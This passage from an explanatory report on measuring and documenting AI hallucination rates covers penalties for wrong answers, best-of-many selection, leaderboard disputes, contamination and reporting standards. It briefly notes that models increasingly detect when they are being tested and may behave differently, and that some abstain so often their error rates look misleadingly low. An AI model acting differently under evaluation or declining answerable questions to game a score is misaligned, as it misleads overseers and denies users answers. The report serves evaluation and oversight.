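Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. The method lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but raised its average score from 0.18 to 0.30 when wrong answers carried a stated penalty of 1 point. It also improved scores when the researchers applied the penalty without telling the models, so the benefit seems to come from the penalty itself rather than from stating it.

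The models declined more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better to decline every question. Other researchers found even less response. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) calls leading models effectively "penalty-blind" when the penalty appears only in the prompt. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models answered almost every question even when penalties were so high that they should have declined most of them.

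*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows how easily a tester could mistake frequent abstention for compliance with a threshold. The main experiments used 12 versions of small open models. When given a rule with a threshold of 0.75, the models declined 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced the share of declined questions by only 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, a higher threshold also made the models decline slightly less. On up to 40% of the questions, a model's decisions contradicted one another, for example by declining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one.

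At the 0.75 threshold, the models with the extra line answered 9% of the questions and got 84% of those right. They were therefore wrong on about 1.4% of all questions, a rate that a supplier could advertise. When told never to abstain, the same models got between 35% and 61% of the questions right, so with the extra line, users lost most of the correct answers the models could have given.

Penalties work better during training. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, models trained with different penalties became cautious to different degrees, although models trained for one penalty did better than a single model adapting to several. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that training with right-or-wrong rewards often worsens probability calibration and increases wrong answers on other kinds of task, which supports the argument about incentives. Also rewarding the model for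 stating its confidence accurately corrected this. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that even a model with 4 billion parameters can learn to judge its confidence about as well as leading models.

It is still uncertain how much of the problem better grading would solve. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate the two experimentally. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses a rescaled version of the same rule, adds that an incentive to answer only when p exceeds t doesn't give a model the value of p.

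Alternatively, separate software can estimate p and withhold doubtful answers. Moon's filter became more selective as the threshold rose, as it should, answering 46% of questions at 0.5 and 4% at 0.9. But when Moon adjusted the estimates on one collection of questions and used them on another, the result could be worse than declining every question. A supplier that uses such a filter should therefore check it on its own customers' questions. Even then, a good score under a stated penalty is only indirect evidence about ordinary use, because bank customers don't state a penalty when they ask about a fee. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

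### The best of several runs

A supplier can also improve its score by testing repeatedly and reporting the best result. Suppose an assistant's true error rate is 3%, and the supplier runs several tests, each with 1,000 new questions. The standard error of each result is about 0.54 percentage points. The lowest error rate will usually come from a test that happened to have easier questions. If the results follow a bell curve, the expected gain depends only on the standard error and the number of tests.

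| Runs | Expected gain of the best run, in standard errors | Expected lowest error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.2% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.0% |

A margin of error doesn't correct for choosing the best of 20 runs. The 95% Wilson interval around a measured 2.0% runs from 1.3% to 3.1%, so the true rate is barely inside it. A larger test helps more because it shrinks the standard error. With 10,000 questions in each run, the best of 20 would average 2.7%.

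The same thing happens when a developer tests 20 versions of a model that are all equally good and releases the one with the best score. This is normal development, and a sensible way to find better versions if some really are better. Separating luck from quality requires testing the chosen version again on new questions. On average, only the part of its lead that came from quality will remain.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

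The best-known dispute about selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, converts the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. The researchers disclose that many of them worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the site.

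The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, testing more versions produced a higher best score, but the paper is inconsistent about the size of the gain, giving about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

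LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers chose the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. It puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to vanish as new votes arrive. LMArena also says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and is open to every company, and that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margin of error.

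That last point is correct, but it doesn't resolve the criticism, because picking the highest score takes advantage of differences within the margin of error. The margins for the two copies were about 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error was about 11 points, and the best of 50 identical copies would gain about 24 points on average. LMArena's estimate of an 11-point gain implies a standard error of about 5, which is plausible for models with more votes. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions would require large real differences among them. Luck alone therefore probably adds about 10 to 25 points, which is enough to pass several rivals but much less than the paper's highest figure.

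LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel before release, the score would be labeled "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. This is the right kind of check, but it can't help if the company releases a different model from the one it tested. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, recounts that the Llama 4 model that had done well on the leaderboard was not the one Meta released to the public.

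### Choosing the test afterwards

Even a supplier that never repeats a test can have many results to choose from. Three public tests, four versions of an assistant and five settings make 60 combinations. Changing only the settings can change the score a great deal, as GPT-5's effort setting did on Vectara's old articles. A supplier that reports the lowest of the 60 hallucination rates may still describe that one test honestly.

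The remedy is to choose the test, version and settings before seeing any results. Moon's study is a useful model. Moon wrote down the hypotheses and the methods for testing them before the main run, stored a digital fingerprint of the plan, and labelled later ideas as exploratory. Moon admits that an outside timestamp covers only part of this record, so readers have to take the rest on trust. A supplier could avoid this by sending its plan to the regulator or the buyer before testing.

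### Questions the model has already seen

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which can include test questions and their answers. This is called contamination. It can happen without anyone knowing, or a developer can train on the test deliberately, which China's standard doesn't clearly prohibit. Either way, the model may answer a test question from memory and fail on a similar question from a customer.

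Rewording test questions can help show whether a model has memorised them. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), accuracy on both law and ethics questions fell by 19.8 percentage points when the wording changed, the largest drops of any subjects. The paper treats this as a sign of memorisation, which is a likely explanation, but rewording can also make a question harder or less clear, and models can be sensitive to wording even in questions they have never seen.

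A private question set gives a cleaner comparison. The tester writes one pool of questions, divides it at random, publishes one part and keeps the other secret. Suppose a model gets 90% of 500 published questions right but 78% of 500 secret ones. The standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points, so the 12-point gap is far too large to be chance, and the random division rules out a difference in difficulty. Humanity's Last Exam has a private set for this purpose. On AA-Omniscience, models had almost the same net scores on the public and private questions, which is good evidence that memorising the published ones hadn't helped them much.

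But equal scores don't show that a model will do as well on other tasks, because training on similar questions can raise both scores. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. They then used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers with another model's on ArenaHard, a set of 500 requests from Chatbot Arena.

| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
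|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but accuracy on MMLU, a general exam, did not improve. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an automated judge and doesn't show what would happen with real votes. The experiment also can't show how much of the gain came from more useful answers to such requests and how much from a style that GPT-4o happened to rate higher.

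### Optimising for the judge

The style of a model's answers can greatly change its score. In 2024 Yann Dubois and colleagues studied AlpacaEval, a test in which an automated judge compares a model's answers with reference answers from GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo itself won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible, so a supplier could have more than doubled its score without changing the model. A statistical adjustment for length narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Longer answers sometimes contain more useful information, so not all of the original gap was due to judging error.

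Factual tests are not immune. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that automated judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

A supplier can end up optimising for its judge even if it never thinks about style. Suppose 40 of an assistant's 1,000 answers are wrong, and the judge catches 20 of them. The supplier's engineers correct whatever caused those 20 and run the test again. The judge now finds no errors, and the supplier reports that its hallucination rate has fallen from 2% to zero. The assistant has improved, but its true rate has fallen only from 4% to 2%, because the 20 errors the judge missed are still there.

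The usual correction for a judge's mistakes also fails here, because it relies on the judge's sensitivity before the changes. The judge caught half of the errors then, but it catches none of those that remain. People have to grade a new sample of answers, including ones that the judge passed.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Their behaviour in a test may therefore differ from their behaviour in use.

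### New questions, secrecy and independent testers

Replacing the questions regularly works best against contamination, because a model can't have memorised a question written after its training ended. It works less well if the new questions resemble the old ones. Even on Chatbot Arena, where users write their own requests, 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. New questions also make it harder to compare this year's score with last year's.

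Keeping test questions secret lets a tester reuse them for longer, but not indefinitely. If a model runs on its developer's computers, the tester has to send the questions there. Singh and colleagues note that companies that connect their own models to Chatbot Arena can collect every request those models receive. A tester can forbid the developer from keeping the questions or, if the developer agrees, run the model on the tester's own machines.

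Independent testing is the best protection against selection, provided the tester obtains the version that customers use, decides which runs count and publishes all of them. LMArena ranked other companies' models, but it published results only for publicly available ones, so the results of a company's unsuccessful private versions stayed hidden. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting how many private versions a company can test at once, for example to three.

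None of these measures deals with abstention. An assistant that declines half of all questions will probably do the same on an independent tester's new, secret questions, and its hallucination rate will still look low. The tester has to count the refusals or penalise errors. The tester also needs people or a different judge to find the 20 errors that the supplier's judge missed.

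## What a score's documentation should contain

A supplier already knows most of what an official needs to interpret its score and could find out the rest. The table lists what the supplier should write down and the error each entry helps a reader catch.

| Entry | Error it helps to catch |
|---|---|
| The exact claim and the intended use | A score for one task offered as evidence about another |
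| The definition of an error, the unit and the denominator | A low rate that comes from counting statements instead of answers, or only the crudest errors |
| How the supplier chose the test questions | Questions easier than the ones customers ask |
| The judge's version, instructions, sensitivity and specificity, and who graded the reference answers | Missed errors and false flags |
| The number of cases and runs, and a confidence interval | A rate lower than the sample can support |
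| Declined questions and omissions | A rate that fell because the system said less |
| Results by group and by severity | Serious failures hidden in an average |
| Every version and setting the supplier tried | Luck presented as quality |
| Who ran the test, who graded it and who paid | A conflict of interest |
| The system version and an expiry condition | A result for a system that no longer exists |

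The claim comes first because the other entries depend on it. Lin and colleagues describe the common mistake of starting from the available data instead of the decision the test should support. A supplier should also say in advance what result would prove the claim wrong. This is one of the criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard by Tegan McCaslin and colleagues for reporting whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The bank's supplier might write that it will withdraw the assistant if more than 5% of its answers are wrong.

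The documentation should also record small changes to the test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on its model o3. O3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test where a model picks one answer from several, so a reader of the report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology. The test's developer, SecureBio, recommends a harder format in which the model has to pick every correct answer, and there o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

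The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to separate luck from quality by dividing their questions into three non-overlapping sets. They use a handful to explore, 70–80% to adjust prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final test. The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and they work poorly for showing that an error rate is low. With 1,000 questions, the final test would have only 200 to 300, and even a perfect result would only support a claim that the error rate is below about 1% to 1.5%. A supplier that wants to claim a low rate should keep most of its questions for the final test.

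The "system version" entry should name the company hosting the model as well as the model itself. The Network warns that hosts may run the same model differently, for example by storing its numbers less precisely to save money, and that this can change what the model can do.

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, cite a medical study that also supports counting omissions separately. Doctors reviewed GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency department visits and found hallucinations in 42% and clinically relevant omissions in 47%, although the average potential for harm was low.

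### A hallucination rate of 1.5%, rewritten

Suppose a supplier tells a regulator that its bank assistant has a hallucination rate of 1.5%. To get this figure, the supplier drew 2,000 questions at random from three months of the bank's customer chats, one per customer, and put them to the assistant. The assistant declined to answer 200. An automated judge compared the other 1,800 answers with the bank's published terms and flagged 27 of them, or 1.5%.

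To check the judge, bank staff graded all 27 flagged answers and a random 600 of the 1,773 unflagged ones. They found errors in 18 of the flagged answers and 12 of the unflagged ones. If 2% of the 600 are wrong, about 35 of the 1,773 should be, so the estimated error rate is

(18 + 1,773 × 12/600) / 1,800 ≈ 3.0%

or about 53 wrong answers. The judge caught only 18 of these, a sensitivity of about 34%. It wrongly flagged 9 correct answers, a specificity of 99.5%. The correction formula for sensitivity and specificity gives the same 3.0%.

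The supplier then has to say how uncertain the 3.0% is. Metrologists do this with an *uncertainty budget*, a list of everything that could have shifted a result, with an estimate of how much. They first correct for known errors, as the supplier has done for the judge's. They then express each remaining source as a standard uncertainty, which works like a standard error. Some of these values come from statistics and others from experience or a manufacturer's specification. If the sources are independent, the combined uncertainty is

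u = √(u₁² + u₂² + u₃² + …)

The supplier's budget has three lines.

| Source of uncertainty | Standard uncertainty, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The choice of these 1,800 answered questions and not others | 0.40 |
| Staff graded only 600 of the 1,773 unflagged answers | 0.46 |
| Graders disagreed about some answers | 0.28 |
| Combined | 0.67 |

The first value is the usual standard error, √(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,800). The second applies the same formula to the 600 graded answers, reduced because they are a third of all the unflagged ones. The third needs some judgment, because the two members of staff who graded each of the 600 answers disagreed about six. The final count of 12 errors includes three of those six. Counting all six as correct would give 9 errors and a rate of 2.5%, and counting all six as errors would give 15 and a rate of 3.5%. Treating every value in that range as equally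 likely gives a standard uncertainty of half the range divided by √3, or 0.28 points.

A random sample of about 640 answers, all graded by people who agreed on every answer, would have the same combined uncertainty of 0.67 points. The 95% Wilson interval for a rate of 3.0% in a sample of that size is 1.9% to 4.6%.

The budget also shows where more work would help. If the supplier ran the judge on 18,000 answers and staff still graded only 600 unflagged ones, the combined uncertainty would fall only from 0.67 to 0.63 points. If staff instead graded all 1,773 unflagged answers from the original test, it would fall to 0.49.

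The statistical models of Keller and colleagues, which NIST illustrated with results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks, can supply some of the information a score's documentation should contain. But NIST is still developing methods to carry every source of uncertainty through to a final score, according to its report on ARIA, a pilot evaluation.

Some doubts don't fit in a budget, such as how customers' questions will change next year. The supplier has to state them as limits. Its complete statement could read:

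> The supplier tested version 3.2 of the assistant on 2,000 questions drawn at random from English-language customer chats between July and September 2026. The assistant declined to answer 200 of them, including 120 that the bank's published terms answered. Of its 1,800 answers, an estimated 3.0% (95% interval 1.9% to 4.6%) contained a statement that those terms contradict or do not support. An estimated 0.7% (0.3% to 1.6%) misstated a fee, rate or deadline. Among 600 answers that the automated judge passed, 5% (3.5% to 7.0%) left out a condition the customer needed to know. The judge flagged 1.5% of answers and caught about a third of the errors. Bank staff graded 627 answers without seeing the judge's labels. The supplier paid for the test and ran it once, after using other questions to choose among four versions of the assistant. Staff graded only 30 answers about mortgages, so the result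 does not cover mortgages. The result expires on 31 March 2027, or earlier if the supplier changes the model, its host, the instructions or the documents.

The statement should come with the judge's name, version and instructions, and the results for the three rejected versions. The next table compares what a regulator could decide from the percentage alone, from the percentage with a sample size and an ordinary confidence interval, and from the complete statement.

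| Question | "1.5%" | "1.5% of 1,800 answers, 95% interval 1.0% to 2.2%" | Complete statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the error rate below 5%? | Can't tell | Apparently | Yes, for the questions covered |
| Is it below 2.5%? | Can't tell | Apparently | Not shown, and the best estimate is above it |
| Can the assistant answer questions about mortgages? | Can't tell | Can't tell | Not on this evidence |
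| Does the result hold after an update? | Can't tell | Can't tell | No, the supplier must test again |
| Is the assistant more accurate than a rival's? | Can't tell | Can't tell | Only if the rival took the same test |

The middle version could do the most harm. Its interval describes how often the judge flags an answer, not how often an answer is wrong, and the corrected rate of 3.0% lies outside it. A regulator with a limit of 2.5% would probably still approve the assistant, because the version looks careful and the whole interval is below the limit.

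The complete statement is still weak on mortgage questions. Even if all 30 graded mortgage answers were correct, the true error rate on mortgages could be about 10%. A supplier that wanted to include mortgages would have to deliberately add more mortgage questions to the sample.

### What existing proposals require

None of the main proposals for documenting AI systems requires everything in the first table. The oldest widely used format is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019 to describe a model's intended use and its performance, broken down by groups of people where possible. In *EvalCards* (2025), Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues object that model cards predate today's general-purpose models and don't require developers to link each result to a benchmark, a prompt and a metric. Their own format, the EvalCard, requires these links and has room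 for outside risk assessments. They also want developers to publish a procedure for disputing a result. But their trial form has no field for the number of test cases, the margin of error or the accuracy of the judge.

Dhar and colleagues also criticise FactSheets, another older format, for describing a whole AI service, which may combine several models. For a bank this is an advantage, because its customers use the service, not the model alone. A draft from NIST is weaker in this respect. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, cover datasets and models but leave out complete systems, because they consider documentation practices for those less mature. Their basic template for models requires only identifying information and makes evaluation results optional. The more detailed default template recommends evaluation results but leaves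 confidence intervals, performance breakdowns and outside evaluations optional. A supplier could therefore follow either template and publish "1.5%" without a margin of error.

NIST's other relevant draft, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark tests. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it has sections on choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results, and is written mainly for technical staff. The International Network's guidance builds on this draft and tells evaluators to check an automated judge against human judgments on a representative sample, report uncertainty, and record which settings they tried and discarded. These entries are among the most useful for catching a misleading score. However, the guidance excludes how to interpret results, so it can't help an official decide what a result permits.

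STREAM has the most detailed requirements for the test itself. A report has to state the number of questions, the exact model version, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and whether anyone compared the automated judge with human graders. Assessors give one point for each criterion a report meets and half a point for each it partly meets. The checklist has no entry for who paid for the test or when the result expires.

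Medical journals have longer experience with reporting rules. STARD, a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, requires confidence intervals, the source of funding, and a table comparing the test's results with a trusted reference. An automated judge is in effect a diagnostic test for hallucinations, so that table would provide its sensitivity and specificity. STARD-AI adapts the checklist to AI, and TRIPOD-LLM covers studies of language models in health care. Mukundan and colleagues note that CONSORT-AI, for clinical trials, also requires the system version, a description of how clinicians worked with the system, and an analysis of its errors. All of these rules are for reporting finished studies, so they don't cover when a product's result expires.

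Two proposals from 2026 start from the claim. One, the "evaluation contract" of Lin and colleagues, has five parts: the capability in question, the opportunities for error, the conditions of use, how events are recorded, and who has access to the data and how independent they are. For the bank, the opportunities for error would be the number of answered questions, and the conditions of use would be the kinds of questions customers ask. Nobody has yet turned the contract into a working procedure, which Lin and colleagues leave to future work.

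Mukundan and colleagues propose a "Validity Case", in which an institution answers seven questions about a claim and an assessor decides how far anyone may rely on it. The assessor can reach four findings:

- The claim has no defensible meaning, so the institution must reword or withdraw it.
- The claim makes sense but the evidence is too weak, so the institution must collect more, narrow the use or hold back.
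- The evidence supports a limited use, and the assessor permits only that use.
- The evidence contradicts the claim, so the institution must stop relying on it and review past decisions.

The bank's assistant would probably get the third finding for everyday questions about fees and the second for mortgages. The other proposals don't link evidence to permission in this way. But the Validity Case doesn't prescribe statistics, so an inattentive assessor could accept an uncorrected 1.5% as evidence. The Validity Case would work best with a technical record like STREAM's attached.

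Mukundan and colleagues add that a limit recorded only in technical documentation may have little effect on how people use a system. For example, if the result doesn't cover mortgages, the assistant should hand mortgage questions to staff.

### How completely developers fill in the forms

Developers omit a lot even when they have reason to be thorough. Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed then available. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully satisfied by at least one report, eight were satisfied only in part, and seven were not satisfied by any. No report included a sample question, fully described how the developer had prompted the model, or said what results would have disproved its conclusions. The best-documented test met 11 of 20 applicable criteria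 at least partly.

Dhar and colleagues tried to fill in EvalCards for three models from public documents. For Gemini Flash 2.0, they could not determine which metric was used for any of its 13 benchmark scores. The developers of OLMo 2, an unusually open model, published a single average for six safety tests, so readers could not tell how often the model hallucinated. The entry for outside risk assessments was blank on all three cards.

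A filled-in field can also mislead. The Gemini card lists a score of 83.6 on FACTS Grounding under "Factual Knowledge", but that benchmark measures whether answers are faithful to a supplied document, not whether they are factually correct.

The largest survey is *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a separate project with a similar name. It gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. These settings are mainly the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. For 180 model-benchmark pairs, both the developer and an outside party had published results, and the outside parties reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average, while the developers reported none.

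Reuel and colleagues also report that the median benchmark had only 3 of the 28 documentation fields they looked for, or 10.7%. This figure probably makes developers look worse than they are. Much of the documentation comes from automatically generated descriptions, which only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had. The median benchmark therefore probably has no description in the database, even if its designers published a good paper about it. Some settings may also be missing because the database didn't include them. Still, an official who consulted the database would find the same gaps.

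Independent results were also rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had published comparable results, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups. Chance could explain some of these differences, because the 5% threshold does not account for sampling error.

### Whether readers use the documents

There is much less evidence about readers. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people (10 according to the abstract), including engineers, evaluators and policy staff. Comments on their platform were generally positive, and one participant thought it saved a lot of time. The policy staff said people in their field have little time for technical details and need clear conclusions. The platform therefore opens with a plain-language summary (for example, that nobody documented how the tester prompted the model) and shows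 the settings in a separate view.

These interviews show that some readers like the format, but not that it helps them make better decisions. Dhar and colleagues accept that the usefulness of EvalCards "remains to be established", and suggest testing whether readers of short and long versions can recognise unsupported claims. Researchers could give some officials only the 1.5% figure for the bank's assistant and others the complete statement, then compare how many in each group would approve the assistant for mortgage questions. If both groups approved it equally often, the effort of writing the longer statement would have been wasted.

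### The cost to small firms

Most entries cost a supplier almost nothing, because it already knows which questions it used, what it counted, how many versions it tried and who paid. Human grading is expensive. If two people each spend five minutes on each of the 627 answers, the work takes about 105 hours, and the supplier has to repeat it after every major update. This burdens a firm with four employees far more than a large company.

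Amironesei and Dunietz recommend adjusting documentation to an organisation's size and capacity. The International Network also recognises that some evaluators have few resources, but leaves open what they should do first. Basing the duties on possible harm would be fairer to the public than basing them on firm size, since a wrong dose from a small firm's software is as dangerous as one from a large firm's. Every supplier would then provide the entries that take little work, and only those whose errors could cause serious harm would also have to provide large human-graded samples and separate results for each group.

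Suppliers could also share some of the work if the company that makes the underlying model tested the automated judge once and gave the results to all its customers. Mukundan and colleagues support this kind of sharing but warn that it can't replace evidence from the setting where people use the system. A judge's accuracy can change with the answers it grades, so each supplier would still need to test it on a small sample of its own system's answers.

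### Audits of the record

A more serious objection is that officials may check whether the form is complete but not whether it is true. Michael Power saw this happen with audits in British public services. Mukundan and colleagues say that a completed template "alone provides no assurance", and want an assessor with the expertise, access and independence to examine the evidence behind it.

An auditor can do this without repeating the whole test. In the bank example, the supplier reports that 2% of the unflagged answers are wrong. An auditor could regrade 50 of those answers, chosen at random, and object if five or more are wrong. If the supplier's figure is correct, the auditor would object only about 0.3% of the time. If the real share were 15%, the auditor would object about 89% of the time, but if it were 4%, only about 5% of the time. A day's regrading can therefore expose a badly wrong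 record, but it would usually miss a small understatement of the error rate.

The audit is only possible if the supplier has kept the answers. The International Network advises evaluators to store complete logs of the system's and the judge's outputs, and Lin and colleagues point out that information not recorded at the start may be impossible to recover later. Documentation rules should therefore require the supplier to keep the logs for as long as it relies on the score.

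Lin and colleagues also warn that the people with the best access to the data are usually the least independent. They don't want to exclude operators, because outsiders often can't run a meaningful test without them. They recommend openness about methods, outside audits and controlled access to the data. The experiment with factories in Gujarat suggests it also matters that the supplier neither chooses nor pays the auditor.

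### Confidential filing and tests held by the authorities

Suppliers can reasonably withhold test questions, which developers could train on, and customer chats, which contain private information, but these concerns don't justify withholding the rest of the record. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, asks evaluators to disclose methods, system settings and uncertainty, but to withhold details that would enable misuse or undermine the test. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single sample question, with parts blacked out if necessary. When a developer withholds something for security reasons, STREAM accepts third-party confirmation instead.

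The supplier can still give the full record to the regulator in confidence. Amironesei and Dunietz expect documents for regulators and business customers to be more complete than those for the public. But outside researchers can't find mistakes in a file they never see, so the public version should contain at least the complete statement, which reveals no questions or customer data.

Authorities can also run the tests themselves. In 2026 NIST launched a programme called AITE, in which developers submit models for testing on data they have not seen. The programme aims to give more objective results than public benchmarks can, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. It starts with image analysis in three fields, including quantum science, according to Bordoloi (2026), in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*,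 so it can't yet measure a text assistant's hallucination rate.

A similar test for bank assistants would let a regulator compare suppliers using the same questions, judge and definition of an error. But every bank has its own fees and customers, so a common test would have to use an invented bank's documents. An assistant could do well on those and still misread a real bank's fee schedule, so the regulator would also need the supplier's sample from that bank's own chats.
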